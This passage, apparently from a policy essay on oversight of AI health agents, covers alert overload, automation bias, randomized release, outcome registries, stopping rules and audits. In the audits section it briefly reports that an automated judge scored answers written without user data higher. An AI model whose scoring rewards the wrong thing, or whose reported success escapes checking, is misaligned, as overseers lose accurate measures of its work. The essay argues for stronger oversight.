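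Reviewers may also stop checking the agent's suggestions. The FDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when people are short of time. It cites general research on urgent decisions, not trials of health agents, but a long queue of alarms also creates time pressure. In the earlier example of an agent that monitors 20 metrics, each user had 2.4 false alarms a year. A doctor with 10,000 users and 1,700 working hours a year would have about four minutes for each false alarm. With 100,000 users, the doctor would have about 25 seconds, even with no time set aside for real disease.

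Clinicians who run a confirmatory test before treatment don't have to rely on the original sensor alone. A clinic can check a hypertension alert with a cuff, or an AF alert with an ECG. This catches false positives, as follow-up did in the German neuroblastoma programme. But a confirmatory test does not detect overdiagnosis, and a positive result may make treatment harder to refuse.

When alerts outnumber the available tests, people with symptoms wait behind people who have none. Some alerts will also go unchecked, as most did in the Apple Heart Study. Mailing people a blood pressure cuff would spare clinics much of the work of checking hypertension alerts. AF is harder to check because a normal ECG on one day does not rule it out.

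### Randomized release and outcome registries

Randomized staged release can detect overdiagnosis because it compares groups instead of judging each case. The company would give a new feature to a random share of its users, and an outside research group would compare their tests, treatments and clinical outcomes with everyone else's. The Quebec neuroblastoma study shows the value of such a comparison before wide release, although it compared regions and did not randomize.

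CMS is building randomization into ACCESS. In the first year, it assigns 90% of eligible applicants to the programme and 10% to a comparison group, whose members must wait at least a year to join. This lets most applicants in but makes the results less precise. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 2% have a heart attack or stroke within a year, and the programme has no effect on either. The 95% range for the estimated effect would run from about 14% fewer events to 16% more. With equal groups, it would run from about 8% fewer to 9% more. A year is also a short time for preventing strokes, so the comparison will probably be more useful for measuring costs, prescriptions and side effects.

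Too many alerts can distort even a randomized comparison. If a new feature's alerts send enough people to clinics, people without the feature wait longer too. Both groups then do worse, and the feature looks less harmful than it is. Researchers could avoid much of this distortion by randomizing whole regions or clinics instead of individual people.

An outcome registry would record what happened after each alert, including tests, drugs, operations and complications. Health systems or insurers are better placed to run it than device companies, because they already hold most of these records. Similar counts revealed the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer in South Korea. A registry for watches would also show how many AF alerts led to a pacemaker or a serious bleed.

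The FDA does not enforce injury reporting under its wellness policy, which leaves a gap here. Doctors would also need a way to record that a device prompted the visit, which the Danish doctor's system did not offer. If clinics are overwhelmed, a registry may contain few follow-up tests only because nobody has done them yet, so it should also count unanswered alerts.

### Stopping rules and independent audits

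A stopping rule states in advance which results will pause a feature. An independent committee should apply it, because the company loses money when the feature stops. Drug trials provide the best evidence for such rules. Stopping early limited the harm in CAST and ACCORD, but it also left NOAH-AFNET 6 with too few strokes for a clear answer.

A health agent could be subject to a rule for overload as well as for harm. For example, if patients wait more than two weeks for a confirmatory test, the company would have to raise the alert threshold until the queue shortens. This would miss some disease, but it would keep patients with the strongest signals from waiting behind those with the weakest. A rule based only on confirmed harm would react too slowly, because alerts that nobody has reviewed produce no confirmed results.

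An independent auditor would examine what the other checks rely on but do not test, such as the agent's objective, its alert thresholds and the data behind its reported success. CMS can randomly audit companies in ACCESS, demand device logs and recover payments for results the companies cannot support. Audits of the scoring method matter too, because the older automated judge in Google's tests gave higher scores to answers written without the user's data, and ordinary quality reports would not have revealed this.

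Audits are more practical than case-by-case review when an agent sends many alerts. From a random sample of 400 alerts, auditors can estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points, whether the agent sent ten thousand alerts or ten million. But if one alert in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, there is a 96% chance that a sample of 400 will contain no such case. Auditors would need a registry of all alerts to find harms that rare.
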